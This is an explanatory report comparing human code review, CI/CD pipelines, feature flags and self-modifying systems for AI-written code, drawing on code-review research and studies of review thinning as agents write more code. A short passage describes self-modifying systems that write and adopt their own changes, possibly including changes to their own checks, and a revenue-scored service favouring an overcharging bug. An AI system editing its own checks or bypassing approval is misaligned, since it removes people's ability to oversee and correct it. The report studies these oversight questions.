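# Human review and autonomous deployment of AI-written code: how four release practices compare on speed and risk

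## What are the four release practices, and on what points do they differ?

A software release delivers new or changed code to a program's users. A large website can have many releases a day, and most of the changes are small, such as a corrected price, a faster search or a new button. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human input, now write many of these changes. A person or a program still has to decide whether each change is fit for use.

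In human review, a person other than the author reads a change and approves or rejects it. A continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD) pipeline automatically builds and tests each change and deploys those that pass. Feature flags and gradual rollout put new code behind a switch that turns it on for only a small share of users at first. In self-modification, a running system writes and adopts changes to its own code without outside approval of each one.

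### From an edit to a customer

Suppose an online shop computes its discounts in one function, which takes an order and returns a price. The marketing staff want to add offers without asking a programmer each time, so a developer has a coding agent rewrite the function.

The agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where its edits affect nobody else. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes how Copilot, the coding agent on the code-hosting site GitHub, edits only its own branch. The person who set the task then chooses whether to open a pull request, request corrections or discard the work.

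A pull request proposes a change to the shared code and holds it until the checks are done. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that people can also discuss the change there and comment on particular lines. While the change waits, a server builds the program with the new function in it and runs the shop's tests, a process called continuous integration (CI). A colleague may also read the change. Then someone merges it into the shared code, from which the shop builds its releases.

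Customers see no change until the shop deploys the new build, which means installing it on the machines that serve them, known as production. For many teams, deploying also releases the code, because everything in the branch they deploy goes live, as *Feature Flags*, a guide for programmers, points out. But a team can deploy code without releasing it. Jez Humble, who co-wrote the book *Continuous Delivery*, called this a "somewhat pedantic fact" in *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010) and gave the example of a team that deploys to a test environment no customer ever sees. Feature flags let teams deploy code to production without releasing it to customers.

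A feature flag is essentially an if-statement. As Hodgson (2017) shows in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, programmers keep the old function, put the new one beside it, and add a line that checks a setting while the program runs and calls one or the other. The setting can differ between users, so the shop might switch the new function on for its own staff, then for a random 1% of customers, then for everyone. Each customer stays in the same group throughout, so prices don't switch back and forth between visits.

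A gradual rollout can also be done by server, with the new version running on a few servers and the old one on the rest. The first small step is called a canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. Engineers compare the canary with the rest of the service, and stop the rollout or reverse it if the canary does clearly worse. This comparison is needed because test environments never match production exactly. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google now assumes every new release may contain one or more bugs.

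If the new discounts go wrong, the shop rolls back, which means returning production to its earlier behaviour. It can switch the flag off, redeploy an older build or, during a canary release, reroute users to the old version, as *Canary Release* describes. The faulty function stays in the shared code until the shop makes a revert, a new change that undoes the merged one.

### Who presses the button

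The abbreviation CD covers both continuous delivery and continuous deployment. Under continuous delivery, a team keeps every build ready to release, and a person decides when to release one. Under continuous deployment, every change that passes the tests goes to production automatically. According to O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment*, the difference is that continuous deployment automates the final production decision. A team can't do continuous deployment without continuous delivery, as Fowler's *Continuous Delivery* (2013) notes.

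Many teams choose to stop at continuous delivery. Humble mentions products in which software changes depend on hardware changes, which usually makes it impossible to release every good build. For AI-written code, the manual release step is a weak human check, because a manager can approve a release without reading any of the code.

### Which gates a change must pass

Human review takes place before the merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can require a set number of approvals, including one from the designated owner of the affected code and one from someone other than the last person to edit the change. It can also cancel old approvals whenever the author adds new edits. Separate settings let the team require automated checks and have changes merge automatically once every condition is met. These rules don't guarantee full oversight, because administrators are exempt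 by default and a required check that ends with the status "skipped" counts as satisfied.

Each gate is set separately, so a team can combine human review with CI/CD. The shop can require a colleague's approval and passing tests before the merge, deploy automatically after it, and keep the new function behind a flag at 1%. Three of the four practices then apply to the same change. Teams differ in which gates they use, and the open question for AI-written code is whether a person's approval must be one of them.

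GitHub's rules for Copilot show how quickly the list of required human checks can shorten. By default, according to its documentation, if a repository (a project's store of code) requires approvals, the approval of the developer who had Copilot write a change does not count, and another reviewer must approve it. The automated workflows that build and test the code also do not run on Copilot's edits until a person allows it, because these workflows may hold passwords and access rights. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators drop that permission step.

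GitHub announced the larger step in September in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Copilot can also act as an AI reviewer, a model that comments on, approves or blocks a change, and its approval can now count toward the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. With it on, a team can release a change without anyone reading it if the team requires only one approval, accepts that approval from the AI reviewer, merges automatically and practises continuous deployment.

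That path stops short of self-modification, because people set the tests, the approval rule and the pipeline, all of which sit outside the code being changed. In self-modification, one system both writes and approves the change. The shop's pricing service, for example, would write itself a new discount function, judge it by some score, and start using it. Programmers also use the term when a program only swaps in code that people wrote in advance. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, does this at start-up to suit the processor it is running on.

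### Five points of comparison

DORA, a research programme on software delivery, uses five measures that cover part of what is needed to compare the four practices. Harvey defines them in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*.

DORA measures time to deploy as change lead time, which is the time from when a change enters version control (the system that records every edit) until it is live in production. This makes flagged code look faster than it is, because a function that the shop deploys on Monday may not reach all customers until Friday. The comparison therefore also needs the time to full exposure, where exposure is the share of users, requests or machines on which a change is active.

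DORA has no measure of how much human oversight a practice requires. The simplest measure is the number of human decisions a change needs before it takes effect, along with the hours people spend on them. The count alone can mislead, because a silent approval, one without a written comment, looks the same in the record whether the reviewer read the change carefully for an hour or didn't read it at all.

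The ability to introduce novel code is harder to quantify, so it makes sense to compare the practices by the kinds of change they allow. A flag introduces no new code on its own, since it only selects between paths that someone has already deployed. Human review and CI/CD can release any kind of change, but human review is limited by what the reviewer can follow, and CI/CD by what the tests cover. For example, tests for old discount rules don't specify the correct result for a new kind of offer. A self-modifying system can adopt any code it can write, which may include changes to its own checks.

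Speed of rollback corresponds to DORA's failed deployment recovery time, the time a team needs to recover from a deployment that fails and requires immediate intervention. This includes the time to notice the failure and the time to undo the change. Flags mainly shorten the undoing, provided operators can change the setting without a new deployment. A revert that has to go through its own pull request, tests and approval takes longer. A rollback restores only the code, so if customers were charged the wrong price, somebody still has to identify and refund them.

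The standard figures are least helpful for measuring the risk of subtle bugs. These bugs appear only under rare conditions, so ordinary reading, tests and early use miss them. DORA's change fail rate is the share of deployments that require immediate intervention. A subtle bug requires none on the day it ships, so the deployment that introduced it counts as a success. A better measure is the number of escaped defects, meaning defects that pass every check and reach production, per thousand changes over many months. Because that takes months, people often count reverts instead. Reverts are easy to find in a project's history, but counting them misses bugs that nobody has noticed yet and bugs that someone fixed with a new change rather than a revert.

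Harvey also warns against comparing these figures between very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system. The same warning applies to release practices. A company that ships code without reading it may do so because the code matters less, and then we can learn little from its low rate of serious failures about what review would have added.

### A rounding bug in the discounts

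When a customer has two percentage discounts, the agent's new function wrongly rounds the unit price to a whole cent after each one. The old function rounded once, on the total. An order for 400 pens at $0.99 each, with 10% off and then another 5% off, should cost $338.58. The new function rounds the price per pen to 89 cents, then to 85, and charges $340.00. Few customers have two discounts, so this example assumes that the function misprices one order in 100,000 and gets the rest right.

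A human reviewer could catch this in the pull request, before any customer pays. Reading the code has a great advantage over waiting for a failure, because the two rounding steps are equally easy to see whether one order in 100,000 triggers them or half of all orders do. But the reviewer has to think to ask what happens when discounts combine, and a long rewrite contains many other things to check.

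The automated tests run at the same stage. They catch the flaw only if one of them prices several units with two discounts. If the agent wrote both the function and the tests, it may well have overlooked this case in both. A more promising check is to price many past orders with the old and new functions and investigate every difference. If the tests pass, continuous deployment releases the function to every customer without another check.

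Behind a flag at 1%, the bug does less harm, but it is so rare that the small group may well never place an order that triggers it. The usual measurements wouldn't reveal it either. For an example service that handles product prices, Google recommends monitoring the response time and the codes that report whether a request succeeded, but a wrong price is returned promptly with a success code. The rollout therefore probably reaches all customers with the bug still in the code. The flag helps only later, when somebody complains about $1.42 and the shop can switch back to the old function at once, provided the flag is still there. Hodgson advises that flags of this kind should generally not stay in the code much longer than a week or two, and the complaint may take longer than that to arrive.

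In a pricing service that rewrites itself, only the service's own test of the new function could stop the bug before it reaches customers. If the service scores functions by speed at checkout, double rounding doesn't affect the score. If it scores them by revenue, the overcharge on the pens slightly raises the score. The customer is then likely to be the first person to see the flaw. The shop must then work out which version of the function priced the order, and it can do so only if the service kept a record of every version it adopted.

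## What does human review catch, and what does it cost?

When the shop's developer opens a pull request for the new discount function, a colleague has to stop other work to review it. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, along with the author's description and the results of any automated checks. The reviewer works out what the author intended, looks for places where the code does something else, and writes comments or questions. The author replies or edits the code, and the reviewer looks again and approves. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) found that more than 80% of changes at Google need at most one round of corrections.

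The hard part of reviewing code is working out what a change is meant to do. For their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people at Microsoft review code and interviewed them. Many said understanding the change was their main challenge. Some read the description first, some tried running the code, and in 20% to 40% of cases reviewers asked the change's author in person. Bacchelli and Bird then surveyed 873 programmers, who rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding.

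### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review began as a much heavier process than it is today. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM used for a team of about four: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone. The team then meets for at most two hours at a time, and one member, usually the coder, explains every piece of logic to the others. They look only for errors and leave the solutions for later. Afterwards, the moderator checks every correction, and if the corrections touch more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

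For operating-system code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, plus 16 hours of corrections per thousand lines. If four people prepare and attend, a thousand lines take about 75 person-hours, including corrections.

Fagan's best-known result comes from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote an application of 4,439 statements and teams of three to five people inspected its design and then its code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8 per thousand, and the first six months of use revealed none, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. That figure covers design and code inspections together, on one small program. It also leaves out errors that nobody had found after six months of use, and a subtle bug could easily stay hidden for longer than that.

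Few companies adopted inspections. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, attribute this to complaints about time and cost. NASA still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software that affects safety or mission success. Elsewhere, the usual practice is now the pull request or something like it, with no meeting or assigned roles. Cipriani (2021), in *Code Review is Work*, cites research in which an inspection took ten days and a modern review took one day.

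Google has made its reviews lighter still. Sadowski and colleagues analysed the logs of about 9 million changes that Google's developers made between 2014 and 2016. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer. Even then, when people wrote the code, reviewers approved most changes without comment.

### Few comments concern bugs

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% of programmers ranked finding defects as their top reason for code review, more than chose any other reason. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by hand, they classed only 14% as being about defects. The largest group, at 29%, was about improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines, and the second largest was questions and answers about what the change was for.

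Two years later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) gave similar figures from Microsoft in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. They argued that reviews often don't find the faults that should block a change, which is a weaker claim than the title. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and doesn't explain how they counted the comments.

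Earlier studies had similar results. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 findings from 9 industrial and 23 student reviews, and 75% of them had no effect on what the software visibly did. Sadowski and colleagues asked developers at Google about the review of one recent change, and only 2 of 44 said the comments had found a bug.

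Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post replying to Czerwonka and colleagues, points out that reviews can often find bugs even when most comments are about other things. The share of comments that concern bugs depends on how much else reviewers write about, so it doesn't measure the share of bugs they find. If each review has four comments, and each comment has an independent 15% chance of concerning a defect, then about 48% of reviews point to at least one.

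The other studies also look different when we count bugs per review. A quarter of Mäntylä and Lassenius's findings affected how the software worked, which is roughly 190 across 32 reviews, or about six per review. Google's developers made some 20,000 changes each working day, so if reviewers typically found bugs in 2 of every 44 changes, they would find them in about 900 changes a day. A sample of 44 is far too small to establish that rate. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 15% or under 1%, though even 1% would mean 200 changes a day.

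Bacchelli and Bird's sample may also undercount bugs, because it includes only discussions with at least two comments. If a reviewer pointed out a wrong condition and the author fixed it without replying, the sample left that comment out.

Review can also prevent bugs even when reviewers leave no comments, because authors know that somebody will read their code. Evidence for this comes from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco the review tool, analyzed 2,500 reviews and published the results on the website CMCrossroads. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes.

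Smart Bear considered whether authors had found their own mistakes while explaining the code, or whether their notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. After reading 300 of these reviews, it favoured the first explanation, since reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code. I put only moderate weight on this, because authors who write notes may be more careful anyway, and Smart Bear had a product to sell. When a coding agent writes the code, this benefit depends on whether the developer rereads it before asking a colleague to review it.

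### How much a careful reader finds

Researchers can measure the share of bugs that reviewers find by giving them a program whose errors the researchers already know. In one such experiment, participants found more errors with Fagan inspection than with either of two other methods, but they found no more than half of the known errors with any method. The programs were already fairly reliable, so the remaining errors were hard to find.

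Another way to measure what review catches is to follow a program through later stages and count the defects that turn up. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers record the defects they make and find. Developers who reviewed code at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. Reading speed made a significant difference even after accounting for the developers' ability.

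However, these developers were reviewing their own work. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from these courses, recommends that all developers do this before testing. Developers know what their own code is for, which saves most of the effort that Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers complained about. But a developer who misunderstood the discount rules will probably misunderstand them again on rereading. So it isn't clear whether a colleague would find more or less than half.

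The Cisco figures suggest limits on the size of a review as well as its speed. Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear advises against reviewing more than 400 lines at once, going faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, or continuing for more than 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

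I find the evidence on speed more convincing than the evidence on size. Smart Bear counted only the defects that reviewers logged, not the ones they missed, and large changes may have fewer defects per line. At Google, for instance, changes of more than about 1,250 lines are often automatically generated code or large deletions.

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs about seven minutes to read Google's median change and five hours to read a 1,000-line rewrite. A reviewer who approves that rewrite after 20 minutes has covered 3,000 lines an hour, three times the rate at which Smart Bear no longer believed that reviewers were reading the code.

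All of these detection figures come from code that people wrote. We can't use them to estimate what share of an agent's mistakes a reviewer would find, since an agent may make different mistakes, or its mistakes may be harder to notice because the code is tidier.

### What a diff leaves out

Some faults are visible in the diff, such as a misleading name, a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to", and the double rounding in the discount function. Of the 78 comments about defects in Bacchelli and Bird's sample, 65 concerned local logic of this kind, 6 concerned high-level problems and 5 concerned security. High-level and security faults may be rarer, but one senior developer at Microsoft also described reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed security issues.

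Missing code is harder to notice because no line in the diff represents it. If the new function never handles an order with an expired offer, the reviewer has to think of expired offers unprompted. Fagan addressed this problem with a checklist. His list for design inspections begins with missing logic and includes questions such as whether the design tests for every distinct input value. At Aetna, about half of the errors the inspections found were logic errors, and most of those were omissions. So people can find missing logic when they have a checklist and hours to use it, but a reviewer reading a diff for seven minutes without a checklist is much less equipped to do so.

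A change can also conflict with a file that the author didn't touch. Suppose the shop's refund service has its own copy of the old rounding rule. The diff doesn't include that file, so every changed line may look right while refunds come out a few cents wrong. A reviewer who has worked on refunds might think of this, but few others would. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, and some added that these reviewers find subtler defects. Czerwonka and colleagues report that code authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the third review.

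Concurrency faults, which arise when several pieces of code run at once, are harder still to catch. Suppose two customers redeem the same single-use voucher at the same instant. Each checkout finds the voucher unused and accepts it. The code reads correctly from top to bottom, and the reviewer sees the fault only by imagining a second checkout running between two of its lines. Fagan's checklist had an item for this too, on whether an interruption could damage a queue without a lock.

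A reviewer can see the code that causes a load-dependent fault, but has to know or guess the traffic that would trigger it. For example, a function that queries the database once per item works well for a basket of three items, but might bring an online shop down during a sale.

Bacchelli and Bird have no separate category for concurrency or load problems, so I based my ordering on what a diff contains, not on detection rates. The ordering does suggest that review is weak against many subtle bugs, though not against the rounding error, which is visible in the diff.

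### Hours, waiting and interruptions

Sadowski and colleagues estimated from the review tool's logs that Google's developers spend an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's changes, with a median of 2.6. Czerwonka and colleagues cite a figure of six hours a week from a survey by other researchers. People may overestimate when asked, and Google's changes are unusually small, so both figures could be right.

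Citations sometimes overstate the Google estimate of 3.2 hours a week, which is 8% of a 40-hour week. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that coding agents have made human review unnecessary, cites the same study for a claim that developers spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

Changes spend much longer waiting for review than being read. At Google the median review took just under four hours from start to finish. Sadowski and colleagues list medians of 14.7 to 19.8 hours for three Microsoft projects and 17.5 hours for the chip maker AMD, and Czerwonka and colleagues give about 24 hours for Microsoft, with many reviews lasting days or weeks. For most of that time the change is sitting in a queue. The delay therefore depends heavily on how a company organises its reviewers' time, and better organisation could shorten it a good deal without anyone reading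 faster. Cipriani cites research at Microsoft in which authors waited too long for reviews while reviewers lacked the time to do them, and argues that companies should treat review as work and make time for it.

The effects of interruptions are harder to measure. The reviewer has to stop one task, understand another, and then return to the first. The code's author has usually started something else when the comments arrive, and Czerwonka and colleagues warn that the longer the wait, the more likely the author is to introduce new defects when addressing the feedback. Other developers who need the new code also have to wait.

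Fagan thought that inspections saved more hours than they took, because correcting an error early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than correcting it late. The Aetna project took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, against a forecast of 62. I doubt that his ratio applies to a website where engineers can switch off a faulty function in seconds. But it could be about right, or even too low, for a bug that misprices orders for a year without anyone noticing.

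### What else a team gets from review

One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, rather than to find bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius show the practical value of this by citing earlier experiments on pairs of programs that did the same thing but differed in structure. In one experiment, adding a feature to the poorly structured program took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. The many comments about maintainability therefore save work later if somebody keeps changing the code, but they save very little on a script that the shop will run once and delete.

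Review also spreads knowledge. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees mentioned this, although only 8% of surveyed programmers ranked it first. Developers at Google have seen clearly more files than they have edited because they review each other's code. Those in their first year typically get more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, which fits the idea that review trains them. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as an author gets to know the code.

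It is less certain whether review is a good place to settle a design. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 17% of programmers ranked finding a better solution as their main reason for reviewing, but only 4 of the 165 managers mentioned it. At Google, some teams wanted most of the design finished before the first review and others wanted to discuss it during review, which caused friction. By the time a pull request exists, someone has already built one version, so a reviewer who prefers a different design is asking for work to be thrown away.

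Finally, review gives the shop a second person who can answer for the change. Managers at Microsoft did not want anyone to be able to change the code "secretly", and one of them used review to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. If the complaint about $1.42 arrives while the author is on holiday, a colleague can explain what the discount function was meant to do and judge whether it is safe to switch off, but only if they read it before approving it. Even Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a named person to take responsibility.

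## What happened to human review once AI wrote most of the code?

Some AI companies say models now write most of their code. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

Both companies sell coding agents and produced their own figures, which measure different things, since some new code never gets merged. The figures also depend on what counts as written by AI. If an agent drafts a 50-line function and a developer rewrites ten of the lines, a company could credit the agent with 40 lines, 50 lines, or the whole pull request. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* gives a much lower figure of 27.4%, from the analytics company's first-quarter analysis of its data. So the labs are well ahead of the average company, or they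 count more generously, or both.

The number and size of changes matter more to a reviewer than who wrote them. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, worked for days on one very large pull request and concluded that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of this shift comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools, and the researchers regard it as close to a best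 case for AI.

The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used a method called staggered difference-in-differences.

Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26. Meanwhile, colleagues whose use of AI didn't change go from 20 to 22. The method attributes four of the six extra pull requests to AI. It's called "staggered" because developers started in different months, so the researchers compared them by time since each one's starting date. The result is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Output was flat in the months before people adopted AI, which supports that assumption, but a developer who decided to work harder in the same month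 they started using AI would still distort the estimate.

In the researchers' preferred model, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

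### Twice the load per reviewer

By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored changes. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
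| only silent approval from humans | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment that a person wrote. Reviewers gave more substantive reviews in total, even though the share of pull requests that received one fell from 39% to 21%. If the company had 1,000 pull requests a month before and 3,100 after, the number with a substantive review rose from 390 to about 650. The number with no human review at all rose much faster, from 110 to about 990.

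The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. So people did about as much visible reviewing as before, but it covered a smaller share of a growing number of changes. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, and silent approvals were common at Google long before coding agents.

These review figures are simple comparisons over time. The difference-in-differences estimate applies to output, so it can't show how much AI contributed to the fall in review. Part of the fall came from a management decision, late in the period, to start sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

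That decision also affects the waiting times. As the queue grew in 2025, the time from first edit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged changes, then fell in early 2026. Among changes that received a substantive review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its speed by letting changes bypass its reviewers, and those who still wrote comments were slower than before.

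### What the flat revert rate leaves out

Even so, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it's much weaker evidence that the lack of review did no harm.

One problem is that reverts can rise in number while falling as a share of all pull requests. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew 2.6 times. Some of the extra fixes could be repairs to AI-written code that a reviewer would once have stopped, but they could equally be fixes for old bugs that nobody had had time for. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

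The researchers found that within seven days of merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes reflect busier developers more than faulty changes. This measure misses bug fixes made by colleagues, or by the same developer in another repository.

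AI-authored pull requests were also less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. This describes who wrote the reverts, so it doesn't show whether AI-written code needed reverting less often.

The timing of the data is the most serious limitation for subtle bugs. The share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. Much of the AI-written code was therefore less than six months old by then, and a fault like the double rounding in the shop's discounts could easily go unnoticed for that long.

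### Slower, heavier review at 655 firms

Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied far more companies and found what looks like the opposite. Their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the 14 November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopted AI tools, using differences in when firms adopted them.

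After a firm adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from opening one to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. According to Woodruff, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

Two news articles cover an earlier version. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that human reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of pull requests for corrections.

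Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks the queue is a sign that a safeguard is working.

The longer review times don't establish this on their own, because a reviewer with more changes open takes longer to get back to each one, even if they read none of them more carefully. The rise in comments is better evidence, but the count may include comments from AI reviewers. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that, in the earlier version, comments per pull request rose by 35% and AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% includes AI comments and there were almost none before, then every 100 comments became 135, of which people wrote about 104, so human comments per change would hardly have risen.

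The requests for corrections don't have this problem, since Infobae attributes them to human reviewers. They show that people read enough to object, and objected more often. People weren't necessarily reading more carefully, because the same amount of care will produce more objections if the code is worse.

The number of bug reports held steady even though there was more code, which is encouraging. But people only report the bugs they notice, and Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on production failures. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written changes. That person's company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

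The results have changed between versions. When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, it wrote that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. Later versions found that they were moving more slowly. The estimated effect of agents on finished work also changed, from no significant increase to a 13.7% rise in resolved tickets, which the economists consider borderline. Firms had more experience with agents by August 2026, so the newer estimate may describe a later stage of adoption. No journal has reviewed the paper, and the numbers could change again.

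### Has review thinned or deepened?

Both may have happened, because reviewers at the two sets of companies faced very different loads. At the 655 firms, pull requests rose by 35.7%, and Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, or about 6% for each pull request. At the company He and colleagues studied, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer spent the same number of hours as before, each pull request got about half as much time.

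It's hard to add reviewers quickly. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews at the 655 firms. Czerwonka and colleagues found that newly hired engineers need time to learn the code before their comments are much use.

The companies also differed in how much they used AI reviewers. In the version that Infobae covered, 80% of firms had an AI review tool, but AI took part in only 10.8% of pull requests. That figure needs some caution, because UA.News describes it as the share of pull requests for which agents were responsible. If Infobae is right, most firms had the tool but still relied on people. The company with the output target had an AI reviewer on 84% of its pull requests.

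The findings also disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. He and colleagues found both patterns inside one company. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments. After the target came in, the average number of comments per pull request also rose, even though the share with a substantive review fell. The comments may have been concentrated on fewer pull requests, or some may have been authors' replies to the AI reviewer.

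An average can hide this. For example, a team might review 100 changes and write two comments on each. A year later it has 200 changes, merges the easiest 100 without reading them, and writes three comments on each of the others. Comments per reviewed change have risen from 2 to 3, even though the team no longer reads half of its changes. Comments per change overall have fallen from 2 to 1.5. Time to approval has the same weakness because it is measured only for changes that somebody approved.

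Firms probably review more heavily while the extra volume of code is modest, and less once it far exceeds what the people who know the code can handle. One company's experience can't establish the volume at which review starts to decline. The company's target may have lowered that volume, since a goal stated in merged pull requests gives everyone a reason to approve quickly. As Woodruff suggests, the firms in the Harvard study may be more careful than most because they pay for software that monitors their engineering.

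The pressure to review less will probably grow. Woodruff reports on a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A five-year forecast deserves little trust in a field that changes every few months, but a manager who believes even part of it has a strong reason to let more changes through automatically.

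### How many changes does nobody read?

Even within one company, the share of pull requests without human review depends on what counts as review. At the company with the output target, 32% of pull requests eventually had no human review. The figure is 79% if an approval must include a written comment to count, and at most 16% if the AI reviewer's comments count as review. Measuring human review required careful filtering because bots produced about 38% of the review records.

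Estimates from open-source projects vary even more easily. Many public repositories have a single maintainer, who merges their own work because nobody else is there to review it. A sample with many such repositories will show a high rate of unreviewed changes whether or not an agent wrote them, while a sample of large projects with strict approval rules will show a low rate. Researchers also disagree on whether merging someone else's pull request counts as reviewing it when no separate approval is recorded. So a difference between two no-review rates may reflect the choice of projects or definitions more than how people treat AI-written code.

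Speed is also hard to interpret in open source. Earlier research summarised by He and colleagues found that agent-written pull requests merge faster than others, but maintainers accept fewer of them. If maintainers reject or ignore the difficult ones, the rest will be easy to merge, and their speed will show little about how carefully anyone read them. Other work they summarise found that the extra output left more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

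Developers' own accounts can suggest reasons for all this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of cause and effect from what practitioners have written, including posts on Medium, LinkedIn and the programmers' site DEV Community. Such accounts can't show how common each reason is, because people with a strong opinion or a product to promote are more likely to post.

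### What the vendors' data add

Companies that sell engineering analytics have published some of the most quoted numbers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites one of them, Faros AI, which analyzed more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their pull requests were 154% larger. Review took 91% longer, and the number of bugs rose by 9%.

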